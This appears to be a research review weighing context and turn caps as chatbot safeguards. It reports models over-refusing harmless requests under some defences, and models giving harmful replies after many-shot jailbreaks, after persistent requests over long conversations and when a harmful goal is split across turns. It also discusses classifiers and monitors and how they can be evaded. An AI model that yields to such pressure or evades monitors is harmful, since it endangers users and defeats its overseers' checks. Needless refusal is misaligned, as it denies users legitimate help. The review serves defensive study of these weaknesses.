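A developer's own tests may also be too optimistic. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that targeted fine-tuning had neutralised attacks that used up to 256 examples. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, before Ackerman and Panickssery's training, gave inappropriate replies to about 45% of one set of harmful requests after only 48 examples. The tests used different prompts, so the results do not directly conflict, but a defence that works only on the developer's own prompts is of limited use.

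Other training methods have had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested two, MTSA and MUSE, which train models to resist attacks spread over several turns. MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE cut it to 25%. Scores on a school mathematics test fell by two to three points. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on a test of harmless requests from 9% to 28%, a serious problem for users whose harmless questions sound suspicious.

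Letting the model reason for longer before it answers can make many-shot attacks less effective without any new training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on mathematics problems, using examples that encouraged a particular wrong answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any given prompt length its success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. On harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers reworded the requests, the success rate rose to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning did not clearly help. They attributed this to ambiguity about which replies broke the rules. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, but it generally makes the model more useful.

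A company can also check the model's output without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the input and another assesses Claude's reply as it is written, stopping it if it appears harmful. The output check works against many-shot jailbreaking because a harmful reply is still recognisable, whatever prompt led to it. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power.

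Anthropic has since reduced those drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that screens each exchange with a lightweight detector and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs about a fortieth of the extra computing power of a system that runs a full classifier on every exchange. For the most dangerous topics, this looks like a much better trade-off than a short context. But a classifier covers only the kinds of content its developer has specified, so one built for chemical weapons would not stop a model from insulting its user.

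### The case for and against a context cap

Anthropic considered limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Such a limit does not depend on recognising an attack, and a company can apply it to a model it cannot retrain. It also works whether the harm comes from the number of examples or the length of the text.

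A cap low enough to make a large difference would prevent many of the uses of long context windows, such as discussing a long contract or research paper. The 4,400 tokens in the illustration are about 3,300 English words, and the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents must all fit within that limit.

The cap would also remove useful examples. If a harmless task follows the same curve as the illustration, cutting 256 examples to 16 lowers the probability of the correct answer from 61% to 13.5%, as it does for the harmful reply. Kim and colleagues cite research in which performance kept improving with thousands of examples or up to a million tokens of context. Someone who wants a model to sort customer complaints into a company's own categories might reasonably supply hundreds of examples.

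Even a very low cap would not be enough to protect a vulnerable model. On Ackerman and Panickssery's insult task, four examples made the original Llama 3.1 8B behave inappropriately in about 42% of its replies. A cap that excluded four short exchanges would also exclude most conversations. Such a model needs better training or a check on its output.

Context caps make more sense for a model that still refuses harmful requests after dozens of examples but might comply after thousands. A limit in the tens of thousands of tokens would block the longest attacks while affecting few chat users. Customer-service chatbots, for example, rarely need to process book-length documents. The same limit would disrupt programmers, researchers and agents much more, although long contexts can also make agents' refusals less reliable. Companies could therefore set different caps for different products instead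 of reducing the window for everyone.

Length limits that companies set for other reasons are usually too high to help against many-shot jailbreaking. At 270 tokens per example, the 500,000-token limit in Anthropic's Cowork product leaves room for about 1,800 examples.

### How vulnerable recent models are

Large commercial models now seem much more resistant to many-shot jailbreaking than those of 2024, at least when attackers use it alone. In tests published in May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Adding a refusal example after the request reduced all four rates to under 5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far more vulnerable to gradual pressure across several turns.

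The figures are only a rough guide. The main results omit the success rate with no examples, so it is unclear how much of the 10% the examples caused. The paper also gives two different success rates for Qwen2.5 7B with 32 examples, 39.5% in one place and 22% in another. The tests stopped at 256 examples, perhaps 70,000 tokens, which would fill only about 7% of a million-token window.

Developers have also replaced all four of these models with newer ones, which may be more resistant, particularly if they reason before answering. These results don't show whether the newer models are more resistant, or what happens with thousands of examples.

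The small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were the most vulnerable in these tests. A developer's cap on context length does little to protect them, because whoever runs the model chooses how much of its context window to use.

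## Repeated harmful requests over as many as 51 replies

A turn cap limits how long a conversation history a user can build up by continuing to press after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, which Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis of Ontario Tech University published in September 2026, follows such conversations for up to 51 turns. Most multi-turn safety tests stop after three to ten.

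### How the experiment worked

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They tested each model on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a health professional, such as drug doses, and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a persistent user, so both sides were equally capable. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

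The study counts depth in messages, not turns. The opening request is depth 0 and the model's replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is the 6th reply and depth 101 is the 51st.

For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. Each tree contained 2^11 = 2,048 different conversations, and there were ten trees for each combination of model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they could not explore long conversations this way. They instead sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per combination and ran each to depth 101, for about 765,000 replies in all. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the results also cover what models did afterward.

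### How fast safety declined

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

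The safe-response rate was 85–100% at the first reply, 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. It began to fall at around the second or third reply (depth 3 or 4).

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each model's total decline happened by the sixth reply. The rate fell by 8 to 11 percentage points per turn between the first reply and the sixth, then by less than half a point per turn in most cases over the next 45 turns.

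The starting rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 replies, two first replies in each of ten trees. A model with a true failure rate of 5% could easily give 20 safe replies out of 20 and score 100%. The sixth-reply figures draw on far more replies, but these are not independent, because all the replies in a tree descend from the same two first replies. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall of 39 points or more in all six combinations.

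### What a turn cap would have prevented

Salmani and Lewis did not test a cap or a reset, so any conclusion about turn caps is an inference from these figures. With a six-turn cap, 39–62% of replies at the last turn would still have been unsafe. Microsoft originally limited Bing Chat to five turns, one fewer than this cap. Only a cap of one or two turns would have ended conversations before the decline began, and a cap that short would make a chatbot much less useful.

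A six-turn cap would have prevented the still higher rates of unsafe replies at the fifty-first reply (56–85%), provided the user did not start a new session. Whether it helps against a returning user depends on the harm. With weapons, a single unsafe answer may be enough. The sixth reply to the weapons request was unsafe in 39–48% of cases, so at least that share of six-turn sessions contained an unsafe reply. If each new session is an independent try, the chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in three sessions is at least 77–86%.

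The cap looks better where harm builds up with each unsafe reply, as it might for someone following bad medical advice for weeks. If Llama 3.2 3B's safety on the medical request declined in a straight line between the measured points, one session of 51 turns would contain about 32 unsafe replies. Splitting those turns into sessions of six would reduce the total to about 14, but only if every restart returned the model to its first-reply behaviour.

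### Accumulated history or more attempts

The number of attempts alone cannot explain the decline. If the risk per turn were constant, the fifty-first reply would be as safe as the first, so something must have changed as the conversations went on.

From around depth 30 to 40, or roughly the fifteenth to twentieth reply, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the cause was not a more aggressive or more skilful user. If a reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have led to safer replies. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect the accumulated history, because earlier requests and the model's own concessions remain in the context and make further concessions more likely. This would be the same kind of imitation that many-shot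 jailbreaking exploits.

However, a user can pursue a harmful aim with messages that look harmless. A request to "go on" means something different after a partial answer about weapons than after a recipe, and Salmani and Lewis caution that Llama Guard may label such messages safe. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a user who is already getting answers doesn't need to push. The simulated user was also a language model and may have drifted from its adversarial instructions.

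The decline also doesn't show that a first failure is more likely in later turns. If each turn had a 10% chance of producing the first unsafe reply, and the model never recovered afterwards, the safe-response rate would be 90% at the first reply and 53% at the sixth, even though the risk of a first failure never changed. The rate would be below 1% at the fifty-first reply, so the models in the study must have recovered sometimes or become harder to sway. If the risk of a first failure is constant, a reset would stop a run of unsafe replies but would not delay the first one. Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring the time to the first unsafe reply and how well models recover, which would distinguish these possibilities, but they report only the safe-response rate at each depth.

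### How far the results generalise

Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept. Two requests cannot represent all harmful requests, and the models are small by current standards. Conversation length, the user's messages and the model's earlier concessions all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the decline. A human user might also behave differently from a copy of the model, since people get bored and few would ask for the same thing 51 times.

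The results also depend on one automated judge. Medical advice is hard for such a judge to assess, because a cautious answer about doses may be useful to one patient and dangerous to another. An openly harmful conversation history might also lead the judge to label an ambiguous reply unsafe. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels based on the full conversation with labels based on single turns, but give no figures.

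Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the choice of judge can greatly change the number of failures counted. They had Llama 2 7B answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A method that looked for refusal phrases counted the model as failing on all 50 requests, while a language model that assessed the content of the answers counted 25. Some replies that contained no refusal were incoherent or off topic. Llama Guard is more sophisticated than a search for phrases, and using the same judge throughout makes it easier to compare early replies with late ones. With a different judge, though, the results might well have shown a shallower decline.

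### Starting again without the history

A determined user can eventually get a harmful answer by chance by repeating a request in new conversations, without building up any history. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each, with the same wording and no earlier conversation. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

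A limit on total messages can prevent someone from sending the same request repeatedly, but resets cannot, because every attempt already starts from a clean context. Few people would send a request 10,000 times by hand, but a program could easily, and a company can detect that without limiting the length of anyone's conversation.

Conversation history does seem to increase failures. In the closest existing comparison, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the accumulated history lowered Llama 3 8B's failure rate from 94.0% to 68.5%, so most failures remained.

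### When the history protects

Resetting the context can also make a model less safe. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about types of institution, either directly or after a more extreme version of the question that the model usually refused. With the earlier exchange still in the context, the share of milder questions that Claude Opus 5 answered rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while it fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearing the context after a refusal would therefore have made Opus 5 stricter and the other two more compliant.

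Starting with a harmless question on the same topic made all nine models less likely to answer the opinion questions, which is evidence that extra turns do not always weaken refusals. However, those questions were not dangerous. Jordan also used requests from public tests that the models sometimes refused, mostly requests for instructions or other usable content. An earlier refusal did not significantly raise compliance with these requests on any model.

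Developers sometimes rely on this protective effect. Anthropic instructs Claude to treat all later requests in a conversation with extreme caution once it has refused one for child safety reasons. Resetting the conversation would remove the refusal that triggers this caution.

A length limit can also remove facts that make an ordinary request dangerous. *DailySafe* (2026) includes a test that changes one earlier user message and leaves the final request the same. In one case, a driver planned to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The driver had earlier given the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. Results across 60 such cases show that the models clearly used the earlier message. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan 3.3% of the time when that message contained a risk and 73.3% when it did not, while GPT-6 Sol did so 17.2% and 85.0%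 of the time.

### Harm that needs only a few turns

Salmani and Lewis simulated users whose request the models recognised as harmful from the start. A user can also pursue a harmful goal in stages, so that no single message contains all of it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, June 2026) compares models' responses when a simulated user states the whole goal in one message and when the user pursues it over several turns. The paper defines harm amplification as help that lets people do harm beyond their own skill or at a scale they could not manage alone.

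The harm score is the share of scenarios in which the model produced something harmful, according to an automated judge. The table gives scores for 132 malicious scenarios, with and without a monitor that Guo and colleagues built.

| Model | One turn | Several turns | Several turns with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% |
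| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 14.39% | 0.76% |

Part of the increase may come from the extra chances to fail. If Llama 3.1 8B had a 9.85% chance of failing at each of four turns, it would fail in about 34% of conversations. That is far below 86%, so dividing up the goal probably made it much harder to recognise.

A turn cap would do little here. The malicious plans have at least three steps and average 4.2, so most would fit within five turns. A cap short enough to interrupt them would also interrupt the harmless tasks in the same study, which average 3.8 steps.

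Before each reply, the monitor, a small model, reads the conversation so far and either does nothing or gives the chatbot an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details or refuse. Guo and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe outcomes and penalised unnecessary interventions. In one example, a parent alternated between questions about ordinary parental controls and questions about secretly installing spyware on a teenager's phone. The monitor intervened at the two turns about spyware but not at the other three.

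Its costs were modest:

- **Refusals of harmless requests.** These rose from 8.9% to 11.6% with Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.2% to 21.9% with Qwen3 4B and from 12.3% to 15.1% with GPT-5 mini. The requests came from a set chosen to look risky, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. The best existing classifier for reducing harm on the Llama model raised its refusals to 55.5% and still left a harm score of 29.6%.
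- **Time.** Each turn took 12.9 seconds instead of 9.6 with the Llama model, a 34% increase. The classifier added 90%.
- **Ability.** Qwen3 4B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.1% to 71.9%, and its score on following instructions over several turns fell from 46.5% to 45.4%. A version of the same model that its developers had retrained for safety scored 63.1% and 35.9%.

The last comparison favours monitoring over retraining, but it covers only one retrained model, and Guo and colleagues compared its abilities, not its harm score. They also caution that attackers may learn to evade the monitor. On malicious tasks from a separate test, which were not used in its training, the monitor reduced the harm score for Llama 3.1 8B from 73.1% to 15.4%, a large improvement but slightly smaller than on the original scenarios.

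A restart would erase the messages this monitor relies on, so a company that also uses a turn cap would need to carry the monitor's record over to the next session.

### An experiment on resets

To find out whether resets help against persistent users, researchers would have to keep the number of attempts the same and vary only how often the context is cleared. They could give a simulated user 48 turns to pursue each harmful goal and split them into one session of 48, eight sessions of six or 48 sessions of one. Each explanation for the decline predicts a different pattern of results across these three conditions.

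| Explanation | One session of 48 | Eight sessions of six | 48 sessions of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accumulated history weakens refusals | Safety falls throughout | Safety falls within each session and recovers at each restart | Safety stays at its first-reply level |
| Each turn is an independent chance to fail | Safety stays level | Safety stays level | Safety stays level |
| The user learns what works | Safety falls throughout | Safety keeps falling across sessions | Safety keeps falling across sessions |

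The simulated user would need two versions. One would send the same prepared messages under every schedule, so any difference in safety would come from the model's context. The other would adapt and carry useful material into the next session, as a real user might. If resets worked against the prepared messages but not against the adaptive user, a turn cap would protect people who drift into harmful conversations more than it would stop people who seek them out.

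Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by testing two further conditions. One would replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals of similar length, and the other would replace the whole history with an equally long harmless conversation. If safety still fell with the harmless history, length itself would be the cause. If it fell only with the concessions, editing or removing those replies might work as well as a full reset while keeping the rest of the conversation.

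The experiment should cover many different requests, since Salmani and Lewis had thousands of conversations for each combination but only two requests. Human reviewers who do not know which schedule a reply came from should check a sample of the labels. The results should report both the share of goals for which the user obtained at least one unsafe reply and the safe-response rate at each turn, because a reset might improve the rate without changing the share. Running harmless tasks on the same three schedules would measure whether resets reduce usefulness or increase it, since accuracy can also fall in long chats.

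## Tasks given in pieces, and the value of starting again

A reset affects how well a model does ordinary work as well as how it responds to harmful requests. Users often describe a task bit by bit, and models that guess the missing details early tend to stick with their guesses. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when an instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. Laban and colleagues released a first version in May 2025 and presented the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

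This study and the others in this section measure task success and accuracy. They do not measure whether models comply with harmful requests.

### How the experiment worked

Laban and colleagues used six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They took 90 to 120 existing test instructions for each task and split each one into pieces that together contained the same information. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. Every model attempted each instruction ten times in each format.

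One of the maths problems had six pieces:

1. The user wants the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries.
2. Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls.
3. He also made 300 mini blueberry muffins.
4. A mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one.
5. A normal cinnamon roll has about 600 calories.
6. A normal blueberry muffin has about 450 calories.

The rolls come to 200 × 200 = 40,000 calories and the muffins to 300 × 150 = 45,000, so the correct answer is 85,000. After the first message, Llama 3.1 8B assumed there were four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and made up calorie counts for them, when it could have asked what the pastries were. At the fourth turn it was still adjusting the calorie count of the invented croissant to account for its smaller size. It eventually calculated both totals correctly but never added them, and its final answer was 45,000.

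The scoring favoured the split version because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and keep its best score, even if that score came from a lucky early guess.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average score can fall because the model has become less capable or less consistent. Laban and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing repeated attempts at the same instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, which shows how well the model does when an attempt goes well, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores.

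Suppose two models each get 60% of their answers right across ten instructions. The first always solves six and always fails the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine instructions in six or seven attempts out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Trying again would help only the second model.

Splitting the instructions made models much less consistent. Aptitude fell by 16% (15% in the paper's opening figure), while unreliability rose by 112%. A good attempt and a bad attempt at the same split instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Stronger models were no more reliable than weaker ones in these conversations, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest.

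Making the models' word choices as predictable as possible did not solve the problem either. Unreliability stayed around 30 points, because even a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

These results are a good reason to start again, since the model can usually do the task and a new attempt may well succeed. But the user has to notice that the first attempt failed, which is easy when a program crashes and much harder when a calorie count is too low.

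### The same information in one message

To check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so the pieces contained nearly everything the models needed, and the problem came from spreading them over a conversation.

The amount of text is unlikely to be the cause, because most of these conversations fit within 8,000 tokens and all used fewer than 20,000, far less than most of the models could accept.

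In a separate test, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into between one and eight pieces while keeping the task the same. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the second turn. These instructions were more complex than average, which may have made the two-piece versions unusually hard. Still, a usable turn cap has to allow a second turn, so it could not prevent a problem that begins there.

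Premature answers seem to be an important cause. On the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison was not randomised, so some of the difference may reflect the problems themselves. But the answers grew longer with each attempt, and on four tasks the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Laban and colleagues think the models were building on their earlier attempts instead of discarding the wrong assumptions in them. Nam and colleagues saw something similar when they planted mistakes in models' earlier replies and the models copied them.

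*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts more emphasis on the user's messages. It argues that models misread what users mean by incomplete messages, and reports that rewriting those messages before the model sees them recovers much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a misreading in the first turn does more damage if the model then builds on it.

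Models can do some tasks just as well when the tasks are given in pieces. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a document to translate two sentences at a time, neither model did worse than with the whole document. Each pair of sentences can be translated almost independently, so a later pair does not change the translation of an earlier one.

Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation underestimates the problem, because real users are messier than simulated ones. It could also overestimate the problem, because the simulated user rarely corrected the model and usually supplied only the next fact. A person who saw a chocolate croissant in the calculation would probably object. The experiments covered only English and tasks with fairly definite answers, so they provide little evidence about creative writing or personal conversations.

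### Restating the task and starting again

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. One repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. The other added a final message that told the model its previous answers were wrong and listed every piece. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
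| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both reminders helped, but scores remained well below those from a single message in a new conversation. The final recap contains the same information as the single message, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. The most obvious difference is that the old conversation, including the model's wrong answers, was still in the context. Clearing that conversation therefore appears to add a benefit beyond restating the task.

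The recap is also impractical, because a chatbot cannot predict which of the user's messages will be the last. A simpler remedy is to add a line to the system prompt warning that the user might not give all the information at once, but this raised GPT-4o's average by only about one point.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when the current one goes badly, and to put all their requirements in the first message. A user can ask the model to summarize everything they have said, then paste the summary into a new chat. The single-message scores indicate roughly how well this could work if the summary were complete and accurate, but they don't measure how good the summaries would be in practice.

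### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

Software can also perform the reset automatically. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, present a method that resets the conversation when the model suddenly becomes less certain of its words. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives each possible next token v a probability P(v), the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

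The entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. ERGO averages the entropy over the reply and compares that average with the previous turn's. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

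Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the six tasks. Compared with ordinary conversations that gave the task in pieces, resets raised average performance by 56.6% and aptitude by 24.7%, and reduced unreliability by 35.3%. GPT-4o averaged 75.6 points with resets, 51.4 without them, and 79.2 when it received all the pieces in one message.

Resets alone probably did not produce all of that gain. GPT-4o triggered a reset about once every 51 pieces, or once every eight or nine tasks. Even if each reset had turned a complete failure into a complete success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, not 24. Khalid and colleagues took their baseline scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the two experiments may explain the rest.

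Their comparison of different reset schedules is more informative, because all the schedules used the same set-up. One schedule reset Llama 3.1 8B after every five pieces, which is close to a five-turn cap with an automatic summary. On the database task, accuracy was 26 points above the baseline with this fixed schedule and 40 points above with ERGO. On the software commands, the gains were 8.5 points with the fixed schedule, 4.5 with resets at random times and 12.5 with ERGO. Each test used only 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the results suggest the timing of a reset matters.

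When Khalid and colleagues lowered the threshold so that any rise in uncertainty triggered a reset, Llama did no better and sometimes did worse. Each rewrite can lose details. Llama's table captions were slightly worse with ERGO than without it, apparently because the model struggled to rewrite large tables.

### What the summary should contain

ERGO builds its summary from the user's messages and leaves out the model's replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft, examines when this approach works. It works if the user's messages contain everything the model needs, as they do in the experiments on split instructions. It fails when the user refers to something the model wrote, for example by asking it to sharpen the second sentence of a draft.

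The researchers built a system in which a separate model writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone, then checks the chatbot's earlier work against it. If the model finds a problem, the system discards the conversation and gives the chatbot the specification and a description of any correct work. On coding problems, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. The gain in ordinary use would be smaller, because the researchers chose difficult problems and regenerated only the last reply of each conversation.

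A faithful summary of the whole conversation did not produce the same gain, even with more computing power, and could pass on the original misunderstanding. When the model writing the specification could see the chatbot's replies, accuracy on maths and coding fell below the level with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on the user's requirements did not fix this. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a conversation it has misunderstood may therefore carry the misunderstanding into the next one. Copying over their own messages instead may be safer.

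For tasks that involve tools, however, models need to keep their earlier messages. In a test of customer support for a telecoms company, every model scored 0% when the researchers removed all its previous messages, because the results of its actions were recorded only there. The researchers' own system avoided this, but no version of it did better than keeping the full history. A company that applied the same reset to a maths tutor and a customer support agent would probably improve the tutor but make the support agent worse.

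### Newer models

The original experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models in conversations where the user added details, corrected earlier details or moved on to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. The main conversations contained two changes of each kind over up to seven turns. By the last turn, the model always had the same question to answer as in the single-message version, so the scores are directly comparable. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

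| Task | One message | Two added details | Two corrections | Two changes of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software engineering | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Added details now lower GPT-5.5's score on school maths by only three points. In the original study, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.8 to 67.9 on problems from the same source, but its instructions were split into more pieces. The weakness may therefore have shrunk for simple problems, but it clearly remains when the user's aims change. Results are uneven across tasks, partly because each task was tested with only 50 to 200 questions.

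On maths and database queries, changing the task hurt performance most. Microsoft had already drawn a similar conclusion from Bing Chat, whose turn limit eventually served partly to remind users to start a new chat when they changed topic. But in these experiments the new task reuses some details from the old one, so a reset alone would remove information the model still needs.

When the task changed, restating at each turn everything the user currently wanted raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single message. With 100 questions, the five-point gap could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that a reminder works less well than a clean start.

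Limiting tool calls made matters much worse. Tack and colleagues allowed most models 100 tool calls per turn on the software engineering tasks. GPT-5.1, which was slow to adapt, scored 72% with a single message and 0% in the changing conversations, because it used up its allowance, mostly on searching through files, before it had finished.

### Training models to wait for the details

Retraining can address the problem without ending any conversations. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, started from the observation that the same model does well when it has all the information in one message. They first trained five small models to ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then used two copies of each model. One saw the complete task in a single message, and the other received the same task in pieces and learned to match the first copy's answers.

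When school maths problems came in pieces, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. Before training, they had lost at least 31%. Their conversations used up to 33% fewer tokens, and their performance on single messages stayed largely the same. With a little more training, the improvement carried over to database queries and software commands.

The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models. But where a company can retrain its model, retraining looks better than a turn cap, because users can continue their conversations and the model stops making the guesses that cause the problem.

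### Longer conversations that do no harm

Conversations can also be long when the whole task is given in one turn. *Is Length Really A Liability?*, a January 2026 study, tested three small models on 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test. Each question came either on its own or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 other turns. The final message always contained the whole question, and the models could answer "I don't know".

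The earlier turns were of four kinds. Some asked the model to confirm procedures, such as reading the question carefully, some asked about related topics, and some asked about made-up terms. The fourth kind, misleading turns, used made-up terms and pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The table shows how correct answers changed relative to incorrect ones as each kind of conversation grew longer.

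| Earlier turns | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Related topics | Improved | Improved | No clear change |
| Made-up terms | Improved | Improved | No clear change |
| Misleading | Improved | No clear change | Got worse |

Longer conversations helped or made no clear difference in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 in misleading conversations, where it became less accurate and less willing to say it did not know, so users would have seen more confident wrong answers. Phi-4-mini became more willing to say it did not know as conversations grew longer, whatever the earlier turns contained.

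There are reasons to be cautious about the improvements. DeepSeek answered only 14% of the questions correctly when they were asked on their own and said "I don't know" to 42%, so it had plenty of room to improve. The procedural turns may also have worked as useful instructions, since one of them included a request not to guess. The models are also much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

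Even the misleading conversations do not isolate the effect of length, because each additional five turns contained another round of pressure. Qwen2.5 therefore received four times as much misleading material in the longest conversations as in the 6-turn ones. Salmani and Lewis's study of repeated harmful requests has the same problem.

It matters whether errors come from a conversation's content or its length, because a company can remove or correct wrong guesses and misleading messages without cutting the conversation short. The evidence on accuracy mostly suggests that content is the cause. Splitting a calculation over a few turns caused serious errors, but splitting a translation over five turns caused none, and twenty turns of harmless small tasks often improved the next answer.

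### What this means for turn caps

A cap that simply ends the conversation discards the user's information along with the model's mistakes. Bing Chat's original five-turn limit would have ended the conversation about Andrew's pastries just before the user gave the calories in a muffin. The model could not have answered if the user had typed only that fact into a new session, but restating all six facts in one message would probably have produced a better result than continuing did.

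The benefit of a cap therefore depends on what happens at the restart. Many users won't know to restate everything, but the software can do it for them. When a session reaches its limit, the software could collect the user's requirements into a draft message for the new session and let the user correct it before sending. If the model has produced drafts, code or tool results, the software would also have to carry those over, and the tests with tools suggest that keeping the full history may be better.

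A better summary could make the model safer or less safe. Putting all the user's requests into one message might expose a harmful goal spread over several turns, since the models Guo and colleagues tested were much less likely to help when given the whole goal at once. But a summary made only from the user's messages would drop the model's earlier refusals, which sometimes make it more cautious. A company that adopts such resets to improve accuracy should test both effects before relying on the resets for safety.

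## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations with people in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that OpenAI's rules forbid.

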